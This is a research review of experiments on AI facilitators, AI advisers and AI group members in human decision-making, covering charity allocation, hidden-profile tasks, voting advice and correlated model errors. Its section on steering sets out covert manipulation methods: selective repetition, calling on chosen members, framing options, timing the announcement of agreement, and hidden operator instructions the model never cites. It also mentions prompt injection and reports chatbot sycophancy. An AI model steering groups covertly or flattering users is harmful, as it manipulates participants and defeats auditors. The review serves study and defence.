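Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested LLM facilitators with 879 participants in groups of three and $7,200 in real donations. In each of three rounds, members privately divided a budget among a new set of three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, then privately divided it again. The average of their final divisions became the group's allocation, and groups that agreed more had more influence on the donations.

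The first study, with 204 participants, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators, each with the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second study, with 675 participants, used only Gemini. Each group had one round with no facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a facilitator that looked for problems such as a silent member or a hasty agreement.

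To measure agreement, the researchers converted Krippendorff's alpha to a scale from 0 to 100. The statistic compares how much the members' amounts for the same charity differ with how much they would differ if someone shuffled all nine amounts at random. Identical divisions score 100, and a random shuffle scores about 25. The measure can understate agreement when a group favours an almost equal split. If each member gives 34% to a different charity and 33% to each of the other two, they nearly agree, but their score is 0.

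In the second study, discussion raised the average score by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the problem-spotter. Neither facilitator made a significant difference. Other measures of agreement showed similar results, so the oddity above probably doesn't explain this. More likely, the facilitators had little room to improve the score, since the median after an unfacilitated discussion was already 100.

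### Shifts in who received the money

Two groups can reach the same level of agreement but make different decisions. Out of every $100, the Global Fund for Women received $5.50 less with the problem-spotter than with no facilitator, and $3.80 less with the summariser.

Parisi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, because they had not chosen the size of the study with it in mind. Nine charities and two facilitators allow 18 comparisons. If the facilitators had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% threshold would be

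$$1-0.95^{18}\approx 0.60$$

The simplest correction for making 18 comparisons divides the significance threshold by 18, which lowers it to about 0.3%. Both shifts for the Global Fund for Women remain significant, with p-values below 0.1%, so the number of comparisons doesn't explain them.

The p-values may also be too low, because three people who have just agreed on a split provide little more evidence than one person does. If the test treated them as independent, a p-value of 0.1% could in the worst case be about 6%. Each group also discussed each charity only once, so different people discussed the Global Fund for Women with and without a facilitator. With about 75 groups in each condition, some of the difference could come from what people wanted beforehand.

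The evidence from the first study is weaker. Gemini's groups appeared to give more to an animal welfare charity, but the study had no unfacilitated groups for comparison. Steering is a plausible explanation for these results, but testing it requires a new experiment in which researchers predict in advance which charities will gain or lose.

### Liking the facilitator

Participants in the second study significantly preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. But the ratings they gave right after each round were no higher with a facilitator. They rated feeling heard at 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 without one.

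Participation was no more equal with a facilitator either. The variance in the number of messages per member was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the problem-spotter. Groups with a facilitator also wrote slightly fewer messages, about 14 instead of 15. These counts show that a convener can't use participants' approval as evidence that everyone took an equal part. They don't capture everything people mean by inclusion, because a quiet member may value having their one comment acknowledged.

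In the first study, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote over 500 words per discussion, about five times as many as the three humans combined. Claude Haiku wrote 226, and participants liked it least. The three models differed in other ways too, so this doesn't establish that people prefer a talkative facilitator.

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, found some advantages in AI facilitators saying less. They first tested facilitators with handwritten instructions for three tasks on 432 people. A language model then derived 53 rules from those conversations for a single facilitator, which the researchers tested on 462 new people. This facilitator wrote 29% fewer words than the earlier ones, and reported friction fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale.

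The quieter facilitator's groups did slightly worse on the tasks, though not significantly. In a negotiation over real money, 77% of groups reached a valid division, compared with 85% in the earlier study. The two studies' participants also started with different attitudes to AI, and neither study included groups without a facilitator. So the comparison can't establish that the new rules caused the improvement, or that either facilitator was better than none.

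### Facts that only one person knows

The charity task has no correct answer, so it can't show whether a facilitator improves a group's judgment. Researchers test that with a hidden profile, a task in which a group can find the best option only by pooling facts that members hold separately. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985. Researchers have also given such tasks to AI-only groups, but the groups in the experiments below included human members.

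Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates, Adams and Baker, and every strength counts equally.

| | Strengths all three know | Known only to the first member | Known only to the second | Known only to the third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Baker | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each member knows two strengths of Adams and one of Baker, so all three arrive preferring Adams. A vote would be unanimous and wrong.

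Discussion doesn't reliably correct this, partly because a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each of three members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the group will hear a fact they all know with probability $1-0.7^3\approx 0.66$, but a fact only one of them knows with probability 0.30. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already favour. A facilitator that asks everyone for new information might therefore help, even if it has no information about the candidates.

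### More facts, same decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), an experiment first published in August 2025, tested AI facilitators with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Counting good facts as +1 and bad ones as −1, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2. But each member saw only some of the facts, and on every member's sheet the runner-up scored 3 and the best city only 1 or 2.

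Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to hear from everyone and keep track of pros and cons, and neither had any facts about the cities.

| | Every member added a new fact | The facts mentioned favoured the best city | The group chose the best city |
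|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so the second comparison is weak evidence about how the AI compares with trained professionals.

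The extra facts did not improve decisions, and the differences in the last column are not significant. A rough 95% interval for the AI's effect, compared with no facilitator, runs from 23 points worse to 6 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely. Most AI-facilitated groups mentioned enough facts to identify the best city but still chose another. Facts about the runner-up, which everyone had favoured at the start, were more strongly linked to the final choice than facts about the best city. The facilitator got members to share more facts but did not address their attachment to their first impression.

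### A larger effect on unanimous decisions

The second experiment, published in November 2026, had a more encouraging result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues gave 138 groups of three a choice of three academic job candidates. Members knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and they would earn a bonus if all three chose that person.

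One third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, GPT-5 wrote to the whole group, and in the rest it wrote to each member privately. After new messages, the model scored how helpful three possible responses would be: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or an argument against an emerging consensus. It sent the highest-scoring one only if its score was above 70 out of 100. The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings.

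Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33%) agreed unanimously on the best candidate. With either kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 did (57%). Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with the private facilitator revealed 1.9, which was not a significant increase.

However, this measure combines being right with being unanimous. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report imply that 23 unfacilitated groups voted unanimously for some candidate, compared with 37 groups with private facilitators and 38 with shared ones. Of these unanimous groups, 65% chose correctly without a facilitator, 70% with private facilitators, and 68% with shared ones. The facilitators mainly increased the number of unanimous groups, which were right about as often as unanimous groups without a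 facilitator.

That is still useful when a decision must be unanimous, since producing 14 or 15 more unanimous groups also led to 11 more correct decisions. But a two-to-one vote for the best candidate counted as a failure, so a committee that decides by majority might gain less. Alsobay and colleagues, by contrast, measured majority decisions.

The newer task was also easier in one respect. Group members' private information pointed to three different candidates, so the groups started out divided instead of sharing the same wrong favourite. The two experiments also used different models, group sizes and types of intervention. Without a study that varies these one at a time, it isn't clear whether the newer facilitator was better or its groups were easier to help.

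### An AI that disagrees

When the members of a group all favour the same wrong option, they may need a devil's advocate to argue against it. A person in this role may not believe the arguments and may risk their career by annoying powerful colleagues, a risk that an AI doesn't face.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* tested this idea on 96 people in South Korea. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors", whose briefing encouraged them to prefer a safe option, and one "junior", whose briefing favoured a bold one. The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus.

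Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted counterarguments of its own after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as if they were its own. The seniors did not know about this channel. These are the juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
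|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Relaying juniors' arguments through an AI was supposed to protect the juniors, but it made them feel worse. Some seniors said they ignored the messages because they came from an AI, so the junior had to watch the group dismiss an argument they could not defend as their own. Juniors also had to follow the discussion while working out what to tell the AI, then wait for its next turn.

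The AI's own counterarguments made juniors more satisfied, but the final decisions across the experiment still matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. This is not good evidence that an AI devil's advocate gives a minority more power, although following three people instead of one isn't necessarily a mistake, and these tasks had no correct answer. Someone in charge could even use an AI devil's advocate to make dissenters content with a decision they had no real chance of changing.

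Only 12 juniors experienced each kind of AI, so the averages are imprecise. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) also found that AI counterarguments increased satisfaction, especially for minority members. It used the same number of groups (12) and the same design as the counterargument half of the later study, so the two may share data.

An AI that relays members' views can also distort the discussion. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, which described the system before the experiment, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) warn that amplifying minority views without checking them may introduce new biases. A junior member who argues both openly and through the AI seems to have an independent ally. This resembles a small fake-identity attack, although the second identity has no vote.

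### Steering without arguing

A facilitator can influence a decision without recommending anything, for example by repeating some proposals more than others. In one of the charity discussions, a member suggested giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to a charity for orphans. Another preferred to give 50% to each animal charity and nothing to the orphans, but offered to change. The facilitator restated both splits, then repeated the 50/50 split and asked the members by name to accept it, which they did.

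In one group deciding on charitable donations, the AI facilitator asked twice whether anyone wanted to leave something for the orphans, after all three members had said they favoured the animal charities. The group might have reached the same result without the facilitator. But Parisi and colleagues found in the transcripts that facilitators often restated unusual proposals, which may have made those proposals seem more legitimate. They also measured shifts in donations, but did not vary the repetition to test whether it caused the shifts. If it did, a participant could exploit this by proposing an extreme number at the start.

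Whom the facilitator calls on can matter just as much when people know different things. In the hiring example, a facilitator who wanted Adams to win could ask only the first member for new information. The group would then know two strengths of Adams and one of Baker. The facilitator would need to know who held which facts, but an operator who had prepared the briefings would have that information.

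Alsobay and colleagues found that their AI addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. This may have led more members to contribute, although some felt singled out. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people also complained that AI facilitators with handwritten instructions paid more attention to some members than others. Neither study measured whether the AI's attention favoured one side of a disagreement.

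A facilitator also frames the options. In another charity discussion, GPT-5 mini offered three splits before anyone had proposed one, and labelled the split that gave half the money to Sudan "urgent need". The first member to answer chose it. The facilitator then averaged everyone's answers and asked the group to accept the result. When someone accepted, it replaced their numbers with the average in its next calculation. This shifted influence from a member who compromised, whose 50% for a rainforest charity became 23%, to one who did not, whose 0% stayed at 0%.

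One rule that Liu and colleagues' facilitator learned is to favour questions over numerical templates, because templates could anchor a group to particular numbers. The researchers did not test this rule separately on live groups.

An AI can frame an issue for participants before their discussion starts. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that people who first reflected on an issue with an AI shifted their views by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.30 for people who did a static version of the exercise and 0.24 for a control group. The larger shift could reflect careful thought or steering by the AI. By the end of the discussion, all three groups had moved about equally far from their original views.

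Finally, a facilitator can influence the result by choosing when to announce agreement. Suppose opinion in a group is so evenly balanced that each of two options has a 50% chance of leading at any given moment. A facilitator who can end the discussion at any of four moments, and waits for its favourite to lead, will get its way with probability

$$1-0.5^4\approx 0.94$$

This assumes that the lead at one moment is independent of the lead at the next. Real opinions change more slowly, so the advantage would be smaller, but the facilitator would never have to say anything false.

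In the discussion that left the orphans with nothing, the facilitator announced a unanimous decision with over two minutes remaining. Parisi and colleagues could not measure whether facilitators made groups settle sooner, because every discussion had the same five-minute limit. None of these experiments varied when a facilitator declared agreement.

### When the facilitator wants a particular result

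No published experiment appears to have tested an AI facilitator that deliberately steered a live group of people. The shifts in the charity experiments came from facilitators told to be neutral or simply to help the group agree. If those shifts are real, they count as bias under the definitions used here, and they don't show how far an operator could shift a group on purpose.

The closest evidence comes from human moderators. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, found that moderators could significantly change participants' attitudes and behaviour by expressing their views in a limited way. In an earlier version of the study, *Participatory Decision Making* (2010), 107 students discussed their course's writing and exam requirements in groups of about five before voting on them. Some moderators, chosen at random, supported one of the options.

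Those moderators expressed opinions, which participants could notice and discount. An AI that steered the discussion only through repetition or timing would be harder to notice, though its influence might also be weaker. A participant could also try prompt injection against the facilitator, as in written mediation, because it reads everything participants write. None of these experiments included an attacker.

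Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse a facilitator to steer a group. Their own facilitator follows rules that people can read, and it cites the rules behind each decision to speak or stay silent. This should help an auditor find a badly written rule, but it offers less protection against a dishonest operator, who could add a secret instruction and tell the model never to cite it.

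An auditor who doesn't trust the published rules could compare the decisions of many groups with and without the facilitator. The 5.5-point shift in the charity experiment was detectable only because there were about 75 groups in each condition. A committee that decides once has no other groups to compare itself with, so its members could not detect a shift of that size from the result alone.

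## Many people advised by the same AI

A facilitator posts its messages to the whole group, so members can see what the others were told, but a chatbot advises each member privately. If most members ask the same chatbot before a vote, they may all receive the same mistake without knowing it.

In the earlier example of Condorcet's theorem, 101 independent voters who were each right 60% of the time produced a correct majority about 98% of the time. Suppose they all gain access to an AI that is right 80% of the time. Each person copies its answer with probability one half and otherwise relies on their own judgment. Individual accuracy rises to

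$$0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.6=0.70$$

Each person has an 80% chance of being right when the AI is right and a 30% chance when it is wrong, so the majority is almost certainly right in the first case and wrong in the second. The group is therefore right 80% of the time, as often as the AI. The advice has raised each member's accuracy by 10 percentage points but lowered the group's by 18.

This group loses accuracy because its majority was already more accurate than the AI. If people could only guess, their majority would be right half the time on its own, and the same advice would raise that to 80%.

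### How many independent judges a group is worth

Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling provides a way to estimate the damage. Let $r$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Then $n$ judges are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. The formula compares variances. Averaging $n$ independent judgments divides the variance of the error by $n$, but if the errors are correlated, the variance only falls to $(1+(n-1)r)/n$ of its original value.

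With 101 judges and a correlation of just 0.1, the formula gives an effective number of about 9. Nine independent judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 73% of the time, while 101 such judges do so 98% of the time. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is 10 here.

This is an approximation, since the accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how the shared errors are spread across questions. Suppose one question in ten is misleading and only 13.5% of people get it right, while 65.2% get each of the others right. Average accuracy is 60% and the correlation is 0.1, and a majority of 101 people is right about 90% of the time. If accuracy is instead 75.5% on half of the questions and 44.5% on the other half, the average and the correlation are the same, but the majority is right only about 57% of the time.

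### Different models, similar mistakes

People could try to avoid the problem by consulting different AIs, but this helps only if the AIs make different mistakes. Several studies have measured whether they do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether one contradicts the other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used ten downloadable models to compare pairs of chatbot answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product data for online shops. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked three models to forecast events on the prediction site Metaculus.

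| Study | AI judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Kohli's main test counted an answer as right if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If they had erred independently, that would have happened on fewer than one item on average. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time, whereas a unanimous answer from nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right over 99.9% of the time. The panel's majority did no better than its best single member, and on two other sets of questions it did worse.

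Panels can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, and mixing model families helped because errors were less correlated between families (0.34) than within a family (0.53).

Spiro's figure probably overstates how alike the models are. The study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will therefore always make the same "error", although neither has made a mistake. This shared bad luck raises the correlation between the errors of any good forecasters. But the three models also shared a real fault, since they all overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

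Kohli tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Spiro tested even older ones. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but these results don't show whether their remaining mistakes overlap more or less than those of older models.

### Do the models' errors reach people?

Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors. For 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before the launch with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. Forecasts had moved toward the models' answers, but they had also moved toward the truth, as expected when news comes in. After adjusting for that, the remaining movement was about 2% of the distance to the models' answers, with a 95% interval from −3% to 7%.

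This is weak evidence that people are resisting AI influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It covered just the first few months of ChatGPT, when few forecasters can have relied on it. It also compared their forecasts with those of models that didn't exist yet. Metaculus users are unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to AI.

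People make the same mistakes even without AI. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed 6,608 participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. Groups of three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Forecasters who had received the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. But pairs from the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Teams may have attracted similar people, so seeing the forecasts may not have caused the overlap. If it was the cause, a chatbot that gives everyone the same facts and figures would be a greater concern than one that teaches everyone the same method.

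Researchers were already debating the effects of social influence before chatbots. Spiro cites a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues as evidence that seeing other people's estimates can make a group's answers less diverse and its combined answer less accurate. Later work is more favourable to social influence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues in which one minute of discussion in small groups improved on people's independent judgments. It also cites a 2019 study in which social influence made politically biased crowds more accurate and less polarised.

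These findings are compatible. Influence makes errors more alike, but it can also make them smaller, and the group gains if the second effect is larger. Discussion can reduce errors by letting someone with a good reason persuade the others.

### Novices reading cancer scans

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, measured both effects in an experiment at a teaching hospital in China. They trained 336 medical novices to judge whether growths in lung scans were cancerous. Some had help from an AI during a 25-minute training workshop, some while judging 30 new scans, some at both stages and some at neither. The AI outlined the growth and estimated the probability of cancer. Its assessments were correct for 25 of the 30 new scans.

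The researchers then simulated committees by taking the majority answer of every possible trio within each group. They compared each trio's accuracy with what it would have been if its members had erred independently.

| AI help | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | If errors were independent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
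| Judging only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |

AI help in training made individuals better but their errors slightly more alike, so forming a committee added a little less than it did without AI. With AI help during the task, a committee added more than it did without AI, even though everyone saw the same AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, novices who had received no AI help in training still gave the right answer 67% of the time, compared with 30% in the example of the 101 voters, so they were not simply copying the advice. A majority can correct its adviser if most members keep seeing the evidence for themselves, and here the scan stayed on the screen.

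Some of the gap comes from differences in how hard the scans are, not from influence. The benchmark assumes each person is equally accurate on every scan, but a third of the scans were chosen to be hard, and people tend to fail on the same hard cases. An AI that helps most with those cases would shrink the gap without making anyone think more independently.

In a second experiment, 80 novices used the AI for 15 scans and then judged another 15 without it. Their gap on the unaided scans was 2.6 points, half that of a group that never had AI, and they were more accurate individually. The benefit therefore continued after the advice stopped, at least for the rest of that session.

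However, the overall accuracy figures hide a shift toward reporting cancer less often. Novices who had AI help only during the task raised fewer false alarms than those without AI, but they caught about 71% of the cancers, compared with 79%. Adding committee members can't cancel a tendency that the AI has given to all of them.

### Panels of AI advisers

Some services now show a user several models' answers side by side. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested such panels with 348 people in Japan. Participants made 50 predictions about someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They answered each question, saw the panel's advice and then gave a final answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

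Three advisers beat one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, average accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement within the panel had a strong effect. Participants who were right when all three AIs were wrong kept their answer only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task. If one of the three AIs agreed with them, they kept it 60% to 75% of the time. In panels of five, one dissenter also made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer on the reoffending and dating tasks. But a 3–2 split lowered people's confidence and did not improve their accuracy.

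Some loss of confidence is reasonable after a close split. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that the majority of fourteen independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. Unanimous advice is riskier than a close split if people overlook that the advisers share errors. For example, they may count nine agreeing models as nine separate opinions when the models are worth only two independent judges.

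An operator could exploit this by presenting several copies of one model as separate advisers. This would amount to a fake-identity attack on a single voter. Giving the advisers names, faces and a conversational tone may not make the panel more persuasive. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, these features had no significant effect on how often participants followed the advice. But the experiment measured individuals, so it doesn't show how a group would perform if all its members saw the same panel.

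### Combining separate judgments

An AI can make its own judgment without showing it to people, instead of advising them. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI each decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

A follow-up, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared this method with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The tree did better on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

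People who disagreed with the AI usually kept their own answer. They adopted its correct advice only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. For example, if people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

$$0.7\times 0.8+0.7\times 0.2\times 0.7+0.3\times 0.8\times 0.7\approx 0.83$$

The three terms cover the cases where the person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. If an advised person accepts 34% of correct advice and rejects 80% of incorrect advice, as people did in these datasets, they would be right about 75% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

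The tree needs a second person whenever the first disagrees with the AI, which happened in 22% to 49% of cases. In the first paper, it still used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a three-person majority vote.

The tree is also more vulnerable than advice to a bad AI. When the AI was wrong, the tree did about 12 points worse than advice, because tiebreakers rejected the wrong answer only 47% of the time, while people who had already formed their own view rejected it 80% of the time. When the AI was right, the tree did about 10 points better. If those differences held, the tree would lose its advantage once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. The AIs in these datasets were right 77% of the time on average, but an attacker who chose the cases on which the AI failed could make the tree worse than advice on those cases.

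The method also depends on the human and the AI judging independently. Berger and colleagues show that its benefits shrink as human and AI errors become more correlated. If a doctor privately asks the same AI before giving a "first opinion", the tree checks the AI against itself, and no one calls a tiebreaker when both give the same wrong answer.

### Advice on how to vote

Researchers can compare an AI's voting advice with a voter's stated preferences, even though elections have no correct answer. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election and asked it to recommend a party for each. The data included each person's position on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate policy, and how important each issue was to them.

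For comparison, the researchers used a standard matching method like those that voting advice websites use. It measures the distance between a voter and a party on each issue, multiplies that distance by the issue's importance to the voter, and recommends the party with the smallest total. The parties' positions came from a survey of political scientists.

Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of these voters, while the matching method recommended it to 19%. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the matching method. Most of the additional AfD recommendations went to people whom the matching method had paired with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP.

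The cause is unknown. Gemini may have placed the parties differently from the experts, for example by treating the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration, or it may have weighed the issues differently. Rerunning the test with the experts' party positions given to the model would help separate these explanations. The model also handled voters in batches of 20, whereas real voters would ask for advice individually. Other models might lean another way.

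The advice was good for many individuals. It matched the standard method for just under 70% of voters. Following it would have moved just over half of voters to a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for, and about 12% to one further away. Voters with little interest in politics would have gained most. A ban on voting advice would therefore take useful help away from the people who know least about the parties.

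The effect on an election would depend on how many people followed the advice. In Pew's US survey, about 3% of adults wanted a chatbot's suggestions on how to vote. If 3% of German voters followed Gemini instead of the matching method, a 10-point difference in recommendations would move the AfD's share by about 0.3 points. A shift that small would rarely change who wins, but it could decide whether a small party enters the German parliament, which generally requires 5% of the vote.

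### Flattery and polarisation

The same AI may give different people different advice, because chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and support what they already think. This could push a group apart instead of drawing it together.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with about 1,500 people in the US and 30 kinds of decision, from investing money to supporting a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot for a few minutes before making their choice.

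The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet people who started on opposite sides and used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite.

This is probably because even a flattering chatbot mentioned things people hadn't considered. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used it were more accurate. A version instructed to be more supportive drew people together less, but still left them no further apart than having no chatbot.

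This finding is more reassuring about polarisation than about independence. If people converge because they have learned something true, the group benefits. But on subjective questions, such as how much money to share with a stranger, we can't tell from the study whether they have done so or have adopted the chatbot's own leaning. Sycophancy may give a group some protection against shared errors, because a chatbot that supports each user's first thought gives different people different advice.

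The study also covered single, short conversations, and few of the decisions were political. It doesn't show what months of advice on a divisive election would do.

### Who could bias a shared adviser

The developer can reach the most people, because a change to the model affects every product built on it. Atkinson and Saproza's results show that a widely available model can favour a party by 10 points relative to a standard method, but they don't show that anyone at Google intended this. The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 is better evidence of deliberate interference. Users noticed that change because Grok's answers were so strange, but they would find it much harder to notice if Grok favoured one of two similar parties in its recommendations.

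An operator who builds a service on someone else's model can steer it by changing its instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann created their more supportive chatbot this way. The underlying models were the same, but the new instructions increased the tilt of its arguments toward the user's own side from 29 points to 59. The experiment didn't test whether an operator could favour a political party as easily, but the guideline that increased Grok's support for pro-life posts suggests that instructions can also affect political balance.

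Outsiders can try to plant material where the AI adviser will read it. In Keuper's 2025 peer-review experiment, planted instructions could determine some models' verdicts, but they were placed directly in the models' input. A planted web page would probably succeed less often, because the adviser's search tool must also find it and the model must use it over other sources. A false claim may work better than a hidden command, since a filter for instructions would not catch it.

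Each of the three attackers may need to make the adviser wrong on only one question. In the example of the 101 voters, twenty fake participants reduced the majority's chance of being right to about 50%. An attacker who made the shared adviser wrong on that question would reduce the chance to almost zero, even though half of the answers would still be the members' own. This risk wouldn't show up in the average correlation between members' errors, because the adviser could be reliable on every other question.

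A convener can expose such an attack by asking members to record an answer before they consult the AI, as Tsuchiya and Baba did, and another afterwards. If the majority changes sides, the advice may have decided the result, and the convener can check what the advice was based on. The comparison doesn't show which majority is right, and it fails if members have already asked the same chatbot at home.

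## AI agents as members of the group

Unlike an adviser, an AI member contributes its own answers, and people may adapt to it because they have to reach agreement with it. Much of the evidence comes from games in which a group develops a convention, a shared way of saying or doing something that works because everyone does it. These games have no correct answer, so they show whose habits the group adopts but not whether it judged well.

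### People and AI agents describing the same shape

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 describe a tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. Over 40 rounds, software paired the members at random. Each member wrote one English sentence about the figure, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned people more money, up to 100 yuan (roughly $14). The human participants came from Chinese universities and knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many. The AI agents were copies of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can read images.

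The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity between members' descriptions in the last round.

| AI agents | People | Consensus | Compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | 8.0% higher |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | 23.1% lower |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | 14.5% lower |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | 4.3% higher |

The groups with three and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but they described the figure differently. Members settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, and on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" with 18. A language model rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the descriptions compared the figure to something real. The ratings averaged 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18.

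The agents had two advantages. Before anyone had interacted, their descriptions were much more alike than people's, because copies of one model tend to describe a figure in the same way. In the first 20 rounds, the agents also adopted less of their partners' wording than people did.

How much this mattered depended on how often people met an agent. In the group with 18 agents, each person had an AI partner about 78% of the time, and nearly all of those partners favored the same convention. With eight agents, the figure was 35%, which was apparently enough to disrupt the people's own convention but not to replace it. In the group with three, the agents seemed to move toward the people's convention, but the difference was not significant with so few agents.

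Chen and colleagues also report that the eight agents, a third of their group, scored 60.7% on a measure of contribution to the group's final vocabulary. The measure adjusts for the number of agents and people, so 50% means equal influence per head. A score of 60.7% means roughly that, when the words in the final vocabulary were new, each agent used them 1.5 times as often as each person did.

After the game, people looked back at nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner was an AI and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. They were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, when they thought the partner was an AI. But they were more willing when the description was close to the group's average wording, which is a sign of conformity, or changing one's answer to match others'. In a group made up mostly of agents, the average wording is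 the agents' wording, so conforming means adopting what the agents wrote. The six people in the mostly-agent group were more willing to adopt wording they attributed to an AI, but they agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did.

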